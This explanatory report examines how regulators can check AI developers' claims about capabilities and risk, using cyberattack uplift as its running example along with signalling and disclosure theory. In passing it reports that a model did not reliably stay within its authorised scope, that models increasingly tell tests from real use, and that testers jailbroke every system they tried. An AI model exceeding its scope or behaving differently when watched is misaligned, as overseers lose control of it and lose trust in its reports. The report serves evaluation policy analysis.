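# Verifiable evidence and unverifiable claims in disputes over AI capabilities and risks

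## What do developers and regulators disagree about, and when can a claim be checked?

In disputes over AI capabilities and risks, a company that builds an AI model disagrees with a regulator or outside researchers about what the model can do and what harm could come of it. The company starts with more information. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey guided by over a hundred experts, point out that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and keep much of this to themselves. The leading companies also have more capable models in-house than the ones the public can use.

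Regulators often have to rely on self-report, meaning a developer's statements about its own model or practices, based on work that outsiders have not checked. Outsiders usually need access to check these statements, and often need the developer's consent to get it. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing how well advanced US models can hack, but the framework is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The next month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers.

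### A running example

A developer about to release a model might publish the claim "Our model cannot help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack," and a regulator might doubt it.

The sentence would normally appear in a system card, the document in which a developer reports evaluations and safeguards when it releases a model. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. In cybersecurity, the tasks are often capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately insecure program or website to find a hidden string of text. For example, Amazon's *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports automated cyber tests that consisted of public question-and-answer sets and forty public capture-the-flag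 challenges. The score was the fraction that the model solved in a single response.

A score means little without a threshold, a limit set in advance beyond which the developer must act, for example by adding safeguards or holding the model back. Thresholds tend to describe things that nobody can test directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of biological weapons. Evaluators cannot let an amateur try to build one with a model's help, so they use a proxy, such as a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. Because they also cannot test constantly, they set an alert level below the threshold as a safety buffer.

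The score also depends on elicitation, the effort spent on prompts, tools and training to bring out a model's best performance. For example, it matters whether the developer let the model run commands and see the results, and whether the model got one attempt or a hundred. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about only one testing configuration. The regulator in the example would probably start with elicitation. It might also bring in an independent evaluator, a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or checks its claims.

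### Four kinds of claim

"Our model cannot help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack" is ambiguous, and the two sides can argue for a long time without noticing. The developer might mean any of the following:

- The model lacks the skill. Even with every safeguard off, it cannot find and exploit weaknesses well enough to carry a novice through an attack. This is a claim about capability.
- The model has no tendency to do such things. It does not volunteer instructions for a break-in or attack systems that nobody asked it to touch. Researchers call such a tendency a propensity.
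- The model may have the skill, but its safeguards (trained refusals, filters, monitoring of accounts) keep a novice from getting at it.
- Whatever the model can do, its release will not make serious attacks more common or more damaging. This is a claim about harm in the world.

Capability is the easiest of these to test, but it is easily confused with the strength of the safeguards. A model that refuses to take part in a hacking test will score low however skilled it is. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore asks developers to publish results from both before and after safeguards are added. The difference matters because people do get around safeguards. Computer Weekly reported that AISI's testers found a way past the protections of every system they tried, although the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats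 a model's safety rules across the board) rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. The claim that "the safeguards hold" was therefore strictly false for all of those systems, but a regulator could reasonably care that the newer ones took a skilled attacker several hours to defeat.

Propensities are harder to measure, since capability scores can miss them. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also use honeypots, staged situations in which a model could do harm and apparently get away with it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for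 preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a honeypot can reveal bad behaviour but cannot prove that a model is well behaved, because a sophisticated model might recognise the test and behave differently outside it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use.

Claims about the harm a model will cause in the world are forecasts. That harm depends only partly on the model. It also depends on who wants to attack, what other tools they have and how good the defences are. The closest thing to a direct test is an uplift study, in which researchers give some people access to a model, withhold it from others, set both groups the same task and compare the results.

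### How checkable is a claim?

Economists distinguish verifiable evidence from cheap talk. Verifiable evidence, also called hard evidence, is evidence that the other side, or someone it trusts, can check. Cheap talk is a statement that takes no money or effort to make and that nobody can check. Most of what developers publish falls between the two.

A machine-checked mathematical proof is about as easy to check as any claim can be. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program accepts it only if every step follows from what came before. Anyone can run the program, so readers don't need to trust the author or know whether the author is a person or an AI system. They only have to judge whether the formal statement means what the author claims it means in plain English. No one knows how to write a claim like "cannot help a novice" in a formal language, so it can't be checked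 this way.

A score on a public test is weaker evidence. If a developer reports that its model solved ten of forty public challenges, a regulator with access to the model can download and run the same forty, but it must make sure it uses the same version of the model, the same tools and the same number of attempts. The answers may also have been in the model's training data, a problem known as data contamination, which raises scores.

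Developers have decent reasons to keep test questions private. Unpublished questions are much less likely to leak into training data, and some cyber or biology questions are dangerous to release. A private score may well measure capability better than a public one, but it is weaker evidence for a regulator, who sees only the number and has to take the questions, the scoring and the elicitation on trust. An independent evaluator who can inspect the questions and rerun the test removes most of that problem, at least for people who trust the evaluator.

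A developer could publish the sentence "we judge the risk to be low" as easily after no testing as after months of it. The sentence names no test, threshold or period of time, so hardly anything that happened later would plainly contradict it. Even when it is sincere and correct, it gives readers little or no evidence that the risk is low.

Wording alone can make a claim much easier or harder to check. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, has an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per task. It limits the estimate to tasks like those in its own narrow collection, and adds that the budget understates what leading models can do. Another laboratory with the model and the tasks could try to reproduce every part of that, which it couldn't do for a rating of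 "low".

### Showing that a model can, and showing that it cannot

If the regulator's testers get the model to talk a beginner through a break-in on a realistic practice network even once, the developer's capability claim is false, at least as worded. If they try two hundred times and fail every time, the claim has not been disproved, but it has not been proved either.

The reason is a matter of logic. Write $e$ for a way of using the model: a particular combination of prompt, tools, extra training and number of attempts. "The model can do X" means that at least one such $e$ exists for which the model does X:

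$$\exists e:\ \text{the model does X under } e$$

"The model cannot do X" means that the model fails under every $e$, including the ones that nobody has thought of yet:

$$\forall e:\ \text{the model fails at X under } e$$

A single example establishes the first statement. A list of failures covers only the set-ups on the list, and people keep inventing new ones.

Barnett and Thiergart give a good example of how much a model's failures on a test can understate its abilities. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write past the end of the memory reserved for it. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model a better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools. Its success rate rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. A regulator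 who had taken the 5% as the model's upper limit would have underestimated its success rate with several attempts by a factor of twenty.

Giving a model more computing power during a test may not settle whether it lacks a capability. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. One required a 32-step attack on a company and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose log-linearly with the computing power available during the attack, so multiplying that power by a given factor produced roughly the same gain each time, and the testers saw no plateau. A model that fails with one amount of computing power might therefore succeed with ten times as much. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an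 international research agenda, states more generally that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

A success does not show that a model has a skill if the model memorised the answer or found a loophole in the scoring. One genuine success also leaves open how often the model would succeed again. It is sometimes possible to prove from a model's design that it lacks a capability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the trivial example of GPT-2, an early text model, which cannot process audio because it has no way to take audio in. No comparable argument can rule out hacking skill in a model that has read large amounts of code.

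A developer can more easily support a negative claim by narrowing it. Barnett and Thiergart concede that, for misuse by people, evaluators need only be better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, rather than find everything it could ever do. Against novices that is a realistic aim, especially if the evaluators can use a version without safety training and train it further on hacking tasks, though the advantage disappears if somebody steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. They still think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important routes to misuse. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model lacks a cyber capability, asks for documented elicitation, independent review of that record and of the transcripts of individual runs, and cautious thresholds. Under those conditions,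 failed attempts are some evidence that the model lacks the capability, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many attempts there were and how hard the testers tried. The developer can then support the claim that skilled testers with specified tools and a set amount of time could not get a novice through a particular attack, but not the broader claim that the model could never do so.

### Does the test match the claim?

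Developers and regulators may accept the same score and still disagree about what follows from it. In *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest that policymakers ask exactly what the claim is, what the developer tested, and why the test supports the claim.

The brief's main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts with doctorates score only 65%. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in those sciences. It gives weaker support to a claim about specialised science in general, since the test leaves out medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It gives hardly any support to the claim developers like to draw from it, that the model reasons at graduate level. The brief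 distinguishes a criterion, such as arithmetic accuracy, which a test can measure directly, from a construct, such as reasoning, which is an abstraction that a test can measure only indirectly. Claims about constructs need far more evidence.

The brief is mostly about developers who overstate what their models can do. In the running example the developer has the opposite temptation, but the questions work just as well. The claim contains three undefined words: "novice", "help" and "serious". If the test was forty public puzzles with one response each, then the answer to the third question is poor. Salaudeen and colleagues list five kinds of validity, and the puzzles run into trouble with most of them:

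- Content validity: do the tasks cover everything relevant? A real attack chains many steps together, and a single puzzle may need only one or two.
- Criterion validity: do the scores track an established standard? Somebody would have to show that models with low puzzle scores are also of little use to real beginners.
- Construct validity: does the test measure the thing in question? The puzzles measure a model working alone, while the claim is about a person whom the model helps.
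- External validity: does the result carry over to other settings? Company networks have defenders, and puzzles generally do not.
- Consequential validity: what happens when people act on the result? If a regulator reads a low score as permission to release, an error could be expensive.

AISI commissioned RAND, a US research institute, to run an uplift study that matches the claim much more closely. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill, half of them with access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, attempted three complete attack chains. Most differences in whole-chain completion rates were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain,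 AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained participants, which the researchers treat as limited evidence that beginners gain more.

The developer in the example would welcome that result but should interpret it cautiously. A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, and the trial tested the models with their safeguards on. Half of the participants with AI access ran into refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups to make progress. The trial therefore measured skill and safeguards together, so a regulator cannot learn from it what a novice could do without refusals. The models tested also date from 2025. RAND's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), compares AI agents with humans on offensive cyber operations, and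 its title suggests the opposite conclusion. It calls for tests against active defenders, on the grounds that capabilities now exceed the simpler settings used before. Such tests cost considerably more to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

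## Why does a developer's own report often fail to settle the matter?

Suppose the developer in the running example has tested its model thoroughly, with real novices and active defenders, but publishes only the conclusion "It is safe." The regulator cannot check the evidence behind that conclusion. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave economists the standard way to analyse such situations. In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, which does not itself change either party's payoff, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. How much the receiver can learn from the message depends on how closely their interests align.

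### Why "it is safe" can carry no information

In the simplest version, the model is either safe or unsafe, and the developer knows which. The regulator knows only the probability $p$ that it is safe, and must either permit the release or delay it. Permitting a safe model brings a benefit $B$, permitting an unsafe one causes harm $L$, and delaying either has a value of zero. The developer earns the same from a release whether or not the model is safe.

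Write $\mu$ for the probability that the regulator gives to "safe" after hearing from the developer. It permits the release if the expected benefit at least covers the expected harm:

$$\mu B \geq (1-\mu)L, \quad \text{or} \quad \mu \geq \frac{L}{B+L}$$

If the harm would be four times the benefit, the regulator has to be 80% sure. Suppose it starts at 60%, so it would delay if it heard nothing.

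Now suppose the regulator believes whatever it hears. A developer with a safe model says "it is safe" and gets its release. A developer with an unsafe model can say the same thing and get the same result, whereas an admission would get it a delay. Let $q$ be the share of developers with unsafe models who say "it is safe" anyway. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

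$$\mu = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}$$

If every developer with an unsafe model admitted it, $q$ would be 0 and a claim of safety would be as good as proof. For the claim to raise the regulator's confidence that a model is safe from 60% to 80%, $q$ could be at most 3/8, so at least five in eight of these developers would have to give up a release they could get by claiming their model is safe. None of them has a reason to do that, so $q=1$, $\mu=p$, and the regulator's confidence stays at 60%.

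More careful wording doesn't help. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) proves that this holds for any sender who cares only about the receiver's action and always wants more of it. If some message got a better response than silence, every such sender would use it, so the receiver would learn nothing from it. This happens even when both sides want a safe model released, as they do here.

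A developer with a safe model loses out, because it has to wait even though it tells the truth. If the regulator had initially thought the model was 90% likely to be safe, it would have permitted every release, including the unsafe ones, whatever the developer said.

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) accept that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. They mention an experiment in which bargainers who could talk to each other did better than the theoretical maximum for self-interested players. If a regulator had good grounds to think that five in eight developers would confess, it could rely on "it is safe". But laboratory bargaining is weak evidence of how a company behaves when a major product launch depends on the answer.

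### What makes talk informative again

The argument doesn't hold if the developer would rather not release an unsafe model. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant who would be miserable in a demanding job that she wasn't up to, so she tells the employer her true ability, and the employer can believe her. A developer is in the same position if a disaster caused by its model would cost it more than the release would earn. This is doubtful for cyberattacks, since much of the damage falls on people outside the company.

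The developer's and regulator's interests can also partly overlap. Let $t$ be the model's safety on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants to set the scale of the release at $t$, the developer wants $t+0.1$, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred scale. The developer can't credibly report $t$ exactly. If the regulator believed its reports, the developer would add 0.1. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, and the developer would then add more.

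A report with only two coarse grades can still be credible, however. Suppose that "poor" means below 0.3 and "good" means above it, and that the regulator responds to each grade with the middle of its range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose model is at 0.2 would like a release of 0.3. It could exaggerate only by saying "good", which would overshoot by 0.35, while "poor" falls just 0.15 short, so it truthfully says "poor". With a general bias $b$ in place of 0.1, the cut-off is $\tfrac{1}{2}-2b$, so once $b$ reaches a quarter the lower grade vanishes and the report conveys no information. This partly justifies ratings like "low risk". They are hard to check, but when nobody can check the claim anyway, a coarse grade may be the only kind that a biased developer can give credibly.

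Reputation can also keep a developer honest. In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), a person with uncertain motives becomes credible by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information, but sometimes gains more by using that reputation to deceive. If I were a regulator, I would worry most about a developer with a long run of accurate reports on minor models and one very profitable model to release.

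Reputation also depends on someone later finding out whether the reports were accurate. If the regulator delays a release, it may never learn whether the model was dangerous. Even after an attack, investigators may struggle to trace it to one model. Little adds that speakers who want to look competent may tell an audience what it already believes, or make stronger claims than their information supports.

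In the two-type game, a fine for false statements deters a developer with an unsafe model from lying if the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds the profit from release. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies a range of types instead of two, with a penalty that rises with the size of the lie. Nearly every sender still exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts the claims, so a sender who reported the truth would look worse than it was. Senders with poor news end up revealing it, while those at the top of the scale cluster on the highest claims. The reports approach the truth only as the penalty becomes very large. A regulator in such a system could identify the weak cases but would have trouble telling apart the developers that all claim the best grade.

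### Investors and regulators hear the same claims

Besides wanting to release its model, a developer wants money and customers, which gives it a reason to overstate what the model can do. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, suggest that a race between developers may tempt them to misrepresent performance, and that outsiders' limited access makes this easier.

These opposite temptations can partly cancel out. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a sender whom neither audience could believe in private may be credible when it speaks to both in public. Suppose that convincing everyone that a model is powerful brings the developer 5 units of investment if the model really is powerful, but only 2 if it isn't, because customers soon notice. Either way, regulators respond with restrictions that cost the developer 3. In private, the developer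 would tell investors that the model is powerful and regulators that it is modest, whatever the truth. In public it has to tell both the same thing, and claiming that the model is powerful gains it 2 if that's true but loses it 1 if it's false, so it tells the truth.

The result depends on those numbers. If investors paid 5 in both cases, the developer would always say "powerful", and the public claim would again be uninformative. Developers can also avoid the problem, because capability and risk are different claims. A company can use the same press release to tell investors that its model writes excellent software and to tell regulators that its safeguards stop novices from misusing it.

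Publicity can also make a developer less candid. Farrell and Gibbons describe cases in which a sender would be honest with one audience in private but not if a second audience were listening. A developer might tell a regulator about a flaw that it would not mention in front of investors. This is an argument for confidential reporting, though confidential reports leave everyone else no better informed.

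### When a developer admits to a danger

A developer's admissions against its own interests are easier to believe than its favorable claims. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. Similarly, US courts normally exclude hearsay but can admit a statement so contrary to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Some criminal cases also require corroboration.

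Bayes' rule shows why such a statement can be persuasive even if nobody checks it. The regulator again starts with a 40% chance that the model is dangerous. If 20% of developers with a dangerous model would admit it, and only 1% of those with a safe model would call it dangerous, an admission raises the probability of danger to 93%. The admission is strong evidence, even though most developers with dangerous models would stay quiet, because developers with safe models would rarely make one.

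Critics of the AI companies dispute that 1%, arguing that warnings of danger serve as marketing because a model too dangerous for general use must be impressive. If 10% of developers with safe models would make the same announcement for publicity, the probability after an admission falls to 57%. The strength of an admission as evidence therefore depends on how much it hurts the company and whether the danger also helps sell the model.

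OpenAI's statements about its GPT-6 Astra model worked partly against its interests and partly for them. On 1 September 2026, the company named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level in its own safety framework and said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The announcement restricted what OpenAI could sell and invited scrutiny. But the rating is also a sign to customers that the model is extremely skilled, and OpenAI began rolling Astra out two days later. The company also said that restricted access and safeguards would contain the danger. A regulator could reasonably believe the Critical rating and still want evidence for that reassurance, which served OpenAI's interests.

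OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more persuasive. Reuters, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the public release planned for October after internal safety tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A company gives up far more by dropping a release than by publishing a label, and few customers want a system that exceeds its instructions. Still, OpenAI ran the tests itself. A company can also shelve a product for commercial or technical reasons, and safety is a more flattering explanation than most.

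### How much of what developers publish can outsiders check?

The cheap-talk argument applies only to the parts of a report that nobody can check. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury tried to measure how large those parts are. Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, checked whether a reader could validate each one using only the information released with it, and graded the claims' reproducibility with a six-field rubric. Only 21%, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to the material needed to repeat it. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and the sample is too small to rank companies or estimate the percentage precisely.

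Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* used a larger sample and a looser standard. It graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards (short descriptions that accompany models) on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project.

| Claims | Well supported | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|
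| All 412 | 38.1% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims only | 26.3% | 28.1% |

The remaining claims fell in between. Mahule puts the overall share of well-supported claims at 38.1%, with an interval of 33.5% to 42.8%. That interval accounts for chance in which claims were sampled, but not for whether another reader would have graded them differently. The sample also mixes developers' descriptions of their own models with reports by outside testers, so the overall figure doesn't measure self-reports alone. The weak result for safety claims matters more here, since regulators most need to check those claims.

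Even finding the relevant claim can take work. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) counted 947 different section names in the documentation of five leading models and 100 Hugging Face model cards. Information about usage alone appeared under 97 labels. A regulator who wants to compare two developers may first have to work out whether both are reporting the same thing.

Promises about conduct are no easier to check than claims about models. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments the companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores,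 and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple lowest, with 4. The average was just over half.

A company can score low without having broken its word, because Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but a company may have good security and sensible reasons not to describe it. Readers cannot tell such a company from a careless one using the public record. High scores can also mislead. Several companies earned full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produced either.

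What companies disclose fits their incentives. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which the researchers attribute to market forces, but only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme to detect insider threats.

Outside experts can review a developer's report without being able to test its claims. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, compares the system card for these two Anthropic models with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers assessed how transparent and verifiable the documents were, and did not set out to evaluate the models. Such a review can reveal a missing test or a vague threshold, but it can't show a regulator whether a reported score is right.

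### Relying on the developer for the facts

Precise numbers can depend on the developer as much as vague ratings do. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research its Claude models "lead". The share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had made the ratings. To check the 26%, an outsider would need the internal records of who did what and a definition of "lead" clear enough for someone else to apply. If the rating method stayed the same throughout, a consistent bias would distort the level more than the direction of the trend, so the rise is probably more reliable than the figure itself. It is also unclear which way Anthropic would want to shade the number, because a high figure may both impress investors and alarm regulators.

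The Australian government depended on OpenAI to tell it about access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August 2026 and reported it to the government in September. The regulator in the two-type game knows that there is a model to ask about and can treat silence as a warning. But a government cannot ask for evidence about an incident it has not heard of, unless its own monitoring has detected something. The government would also need to see OpenAI's internal records to check when the company learned of the access and to judge whether it could have reported it sooner.

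## If evidence can be checked, will developers show it voluntarily?

A regulator that knows about a test can ask for the result and draw its own conclusions if the developer refuses. Suppose the developer in the running example has tried its model on real novices and the regulator can check the report, so the developer can withhold it but can't fake it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that under certain conditions even developers with poor results would reveal them. Economists call this unravelling. The standard example is a seller facing a buyer, but Milgrom also mentions a regulated firm that chooses which data to show its regulator.

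### How silence unravels

Suppose a model has a safety grade from 1 to 4, each equally likely. The developer knows the grade and can either prove it or say nothing. The regulator tries to infer the grade, and the developer wants the inferred grade to be as high as possible.

If every developer stayed silent, the regulator would infer the average, 2.5. A developer with grade 4 would then gain 1.5 by proving it. But if grade 4 always discloses, silence can only mean 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so grade 3 now gains by disclosing as well. The same reasoning works all the way down:

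| Grades still silent | Regulator reads silence as | Next to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

A developer with grade 3 would already gain by disclosing at the first step, but the logic is easier to follow one grade at a time. Both sides can work through all the steps before the developer publishes anything. A developer with grade 1 gets the same payoff whether it discloses or stays silent, because others can infer its grade from its silence.

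Vague wording doesn't help the developer either. In Milgrom's model, a salesman can make any true statement, however imprecise. If a developer proves only that its AI model has "at least grade 2", the regulator should assume exactly 2, because a developer with a 3 or a 4 would have said so. Milgrom calls this "extreme skepticism".

If developers really behaved like this, regulators would hardly need powers to compel disclosure. But the argument relies on several assumptions:

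- The regulator knows that the developer has the evidence.
- Disclosure costs the developer nothing, and the regulator won't use the evidence against it, for example to drive a harder bargain.
- The regulator treats silence as bad news.
- Any improvement in the inferred grade, however small, is worth something to the developer.
- The developer can prove everything that matters to the decision.

Suppose the developer's system card reports results on the forty public hacking puzzles but doesn't mention a trial with novices. If all five assumptions held, the regulator could conclude that the trial went as badly as possible. In practice, it has to consider other explanations for the omission.

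### Perhaps nobody ran the test

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a developer can withhold bad evidence undetected when the regulator isn't sure that the developer has any. A developer that never ran a trial usually can't prove that it didn't, so the regulator can't tell it apart from one that is withholding a bad result.

Let safety be uniform between 0 and 1, and let $p$ be the probability that the developer holds evidence of it. A developer with evidence discloses if its model's safety is above some cut-off $c$. Silence then comes from two groups. A share $1-p$ of all developers have no evidence, and their models average $\tfrac12$. A share $pc$ have evidence but fall below the cut-off, and their models average $c/2$. The regulator therefore reads silence as

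$$\frac{(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{2}+pc\cdot\frac{c}{2}}{(1-p)+pc}$$

A developer exactly at the cut-off must do equally well by speaking or staying silent, so this expression has to equal $c$. Multiplying out gives $pc^2+2(1-p)c-(1-p)=0$, and the positive solution is

$$c=\frac{\sqrt{1-p}-(1-p)}{p}$$

At $p=0.5$ the cut-off is 0.41, so developers that have evidence hide the worst 41% of results. At $p=0.9$ they hide the worst 24%. Even if the regulator is 99% sure that the developer ran the trial ($p=0.99$), developers with evidence still hide the worst 9%.

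In the same model, the chance that a silent developer is hiding a result is $1-\sqrt{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of developers that run the test. If half of developers run novice trials, a developer that reports no trial is hiding one 29% of the time. If nine in ten run them, the figure rises to 68%. So the regulator should be much more suspicious when the missing test is standard in the industry than when few companies have tried it.

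This penalizes a developer that is silent because it never ran the trial. At $p=0.9$ the regulator rates its model at 0.24, although untested models average 0.5. But this also gives the developer a good reason to run the trial, since it can show a good result and withhold a bad one.

A law that forces developers to publish every result they have could remove this incentive. If everyone obeyed it, a developer's silence would mean it had not tested, and the regulator would read that silence as 0.5. Test results would also average 0.5, so a developer would expect to gain nothing by paying for a test. A duty to publish therefore probably needs a duty to test alongside it.

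Penalties for concealment can reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied a seller who must pay damages to buyers if he is caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages or his chance of being caught increase. Buyers who expect compensation should be willing to pay more to a silent seller, which makes silence more attractive. The effect of a penalty can therefore depend on who receives the money. The result may not carry over to AI regulation if fines are paid to the state, because they wouldn't compensate buyers.

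### Perhaps the result is too sensitive to publish

Developers also stay silent if disclosure costs them something, as Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982. Go back to the case where every developer has evidence and the regulator knows it, but suppose that publishing costs $k$. If everyone below a cut-off $c$ stays silent, the regulator reads silence as $c/2$. A developer at the cut-off gets $c-k$ from disclosing, so $c-k=c/2$ and

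$$c=2k$$

A cost of 0.1 keeps the bottom fifth of developers silent, and a cost of 0.5 keeps everyone silent. Silence is still bad news on average, but less so as the cost rises, because developers with better models also stay silent. In Jovanovic's setting, spending on disclosure is wasteful because disclosure only moves money between sellers. Disclosure is more useful to a regulator deciding whether a model can be released, because it may prevent a harmful release.

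Publishing evidence in a system card could take staff time, reveal trade secrets, or help attackers who read the details. The risk of helping attackers is greatest when the results are worrying. A transcript of the model getting a novice through a break-in is a guide to breaking in. If the model was useless, the transcript contains little that an attacker would want, though the developer may still want to protect the questions. A developer's claim that a transcript is too sensitive to publish is therefore some evidence of a worrying result, even when the claim is true.

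Sensitivity is also a limited excuse for withholding evidence, because a developer can often publish a score without the method behind it, or show the whole report to the regulator in confidence. If the regulator offers a secure way to do that and the developer still refuses, sensitivity explains very little of the refusal.

### Readers may not treat silence as bad news

Unravelling requires a reader who is sceptical of silence. Suppose the regulator in the four-grade example always assumes that a model with an undisclosed grade is a 2.5. Developers with grade 3 and 4 models will disclose, but those with grade 1 and 2 models are better off saying nothing. The undisclosed models average 1.5, so the regulator overrates them by a full grade on average.

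*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people make this mistake. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who tried to guess it. The sender earned more when the guess was higher. In theory, all senders should have revealed their numbers, except perhaps those who saw a 1. Instead, senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average, and those who expected more generous guesses withheld more, so withholding was a sensible response to receivers' credulity.

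*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, a later paper on senders with several attributes to report, explains the receivers' mistake as a failure to connect what the sender knows with the sender's choice to stay silent. A system card probably makes that mistake easier to make. The players in the experiment could easily see that a number was missing, but the reader of a long document has to know which tests should be there. Mamirov and colleagues also found that developers label their sections inconsistently, which makes a gap easy to overlook.

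Regulators are professionals who can quickly learn the unravelling argument, which should make them more sceptical than laboratory subjects. But they seldom find out what a missing test would have shown, so they rarely get the feedback that the experiment suggests people need. Customers and journalists have less time and training, so a developer that cares mainly about their opinion has more to gain from omitting evidence.

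A regulator can also be too suspicious of silence. *False Modesty* argues that disclosing good news can make a sender look bad. The worst sender with good news has the most to gain from announcing it, so an announcement can suggest that the sender has nothing better to report. If fairly mediocre senders could also have achieved the good news, or if the audience already expects a lot from the sender, withholding it can be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by behaving differently. The paper tests this by looking at when economists use titles such as "Dr" and "Professor" in their voicemail greetings. A leading developer might similarly leave out its result on an easy safety test that every serious competitor passes. That explanation is plausible for a basic refusal test but much less so for a trial with novices, which is expensive and would impress people if it went well.

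### A pass may be all the developer needs

In the four-grade example, the developer gains a little from every improvement in what the regulator believes, but real regulators often just say yes or no. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that a strong sender may then not mind being confused with some weaker ones, as long as the receiver says yes. One example they cite from earlier work is drug companies seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.

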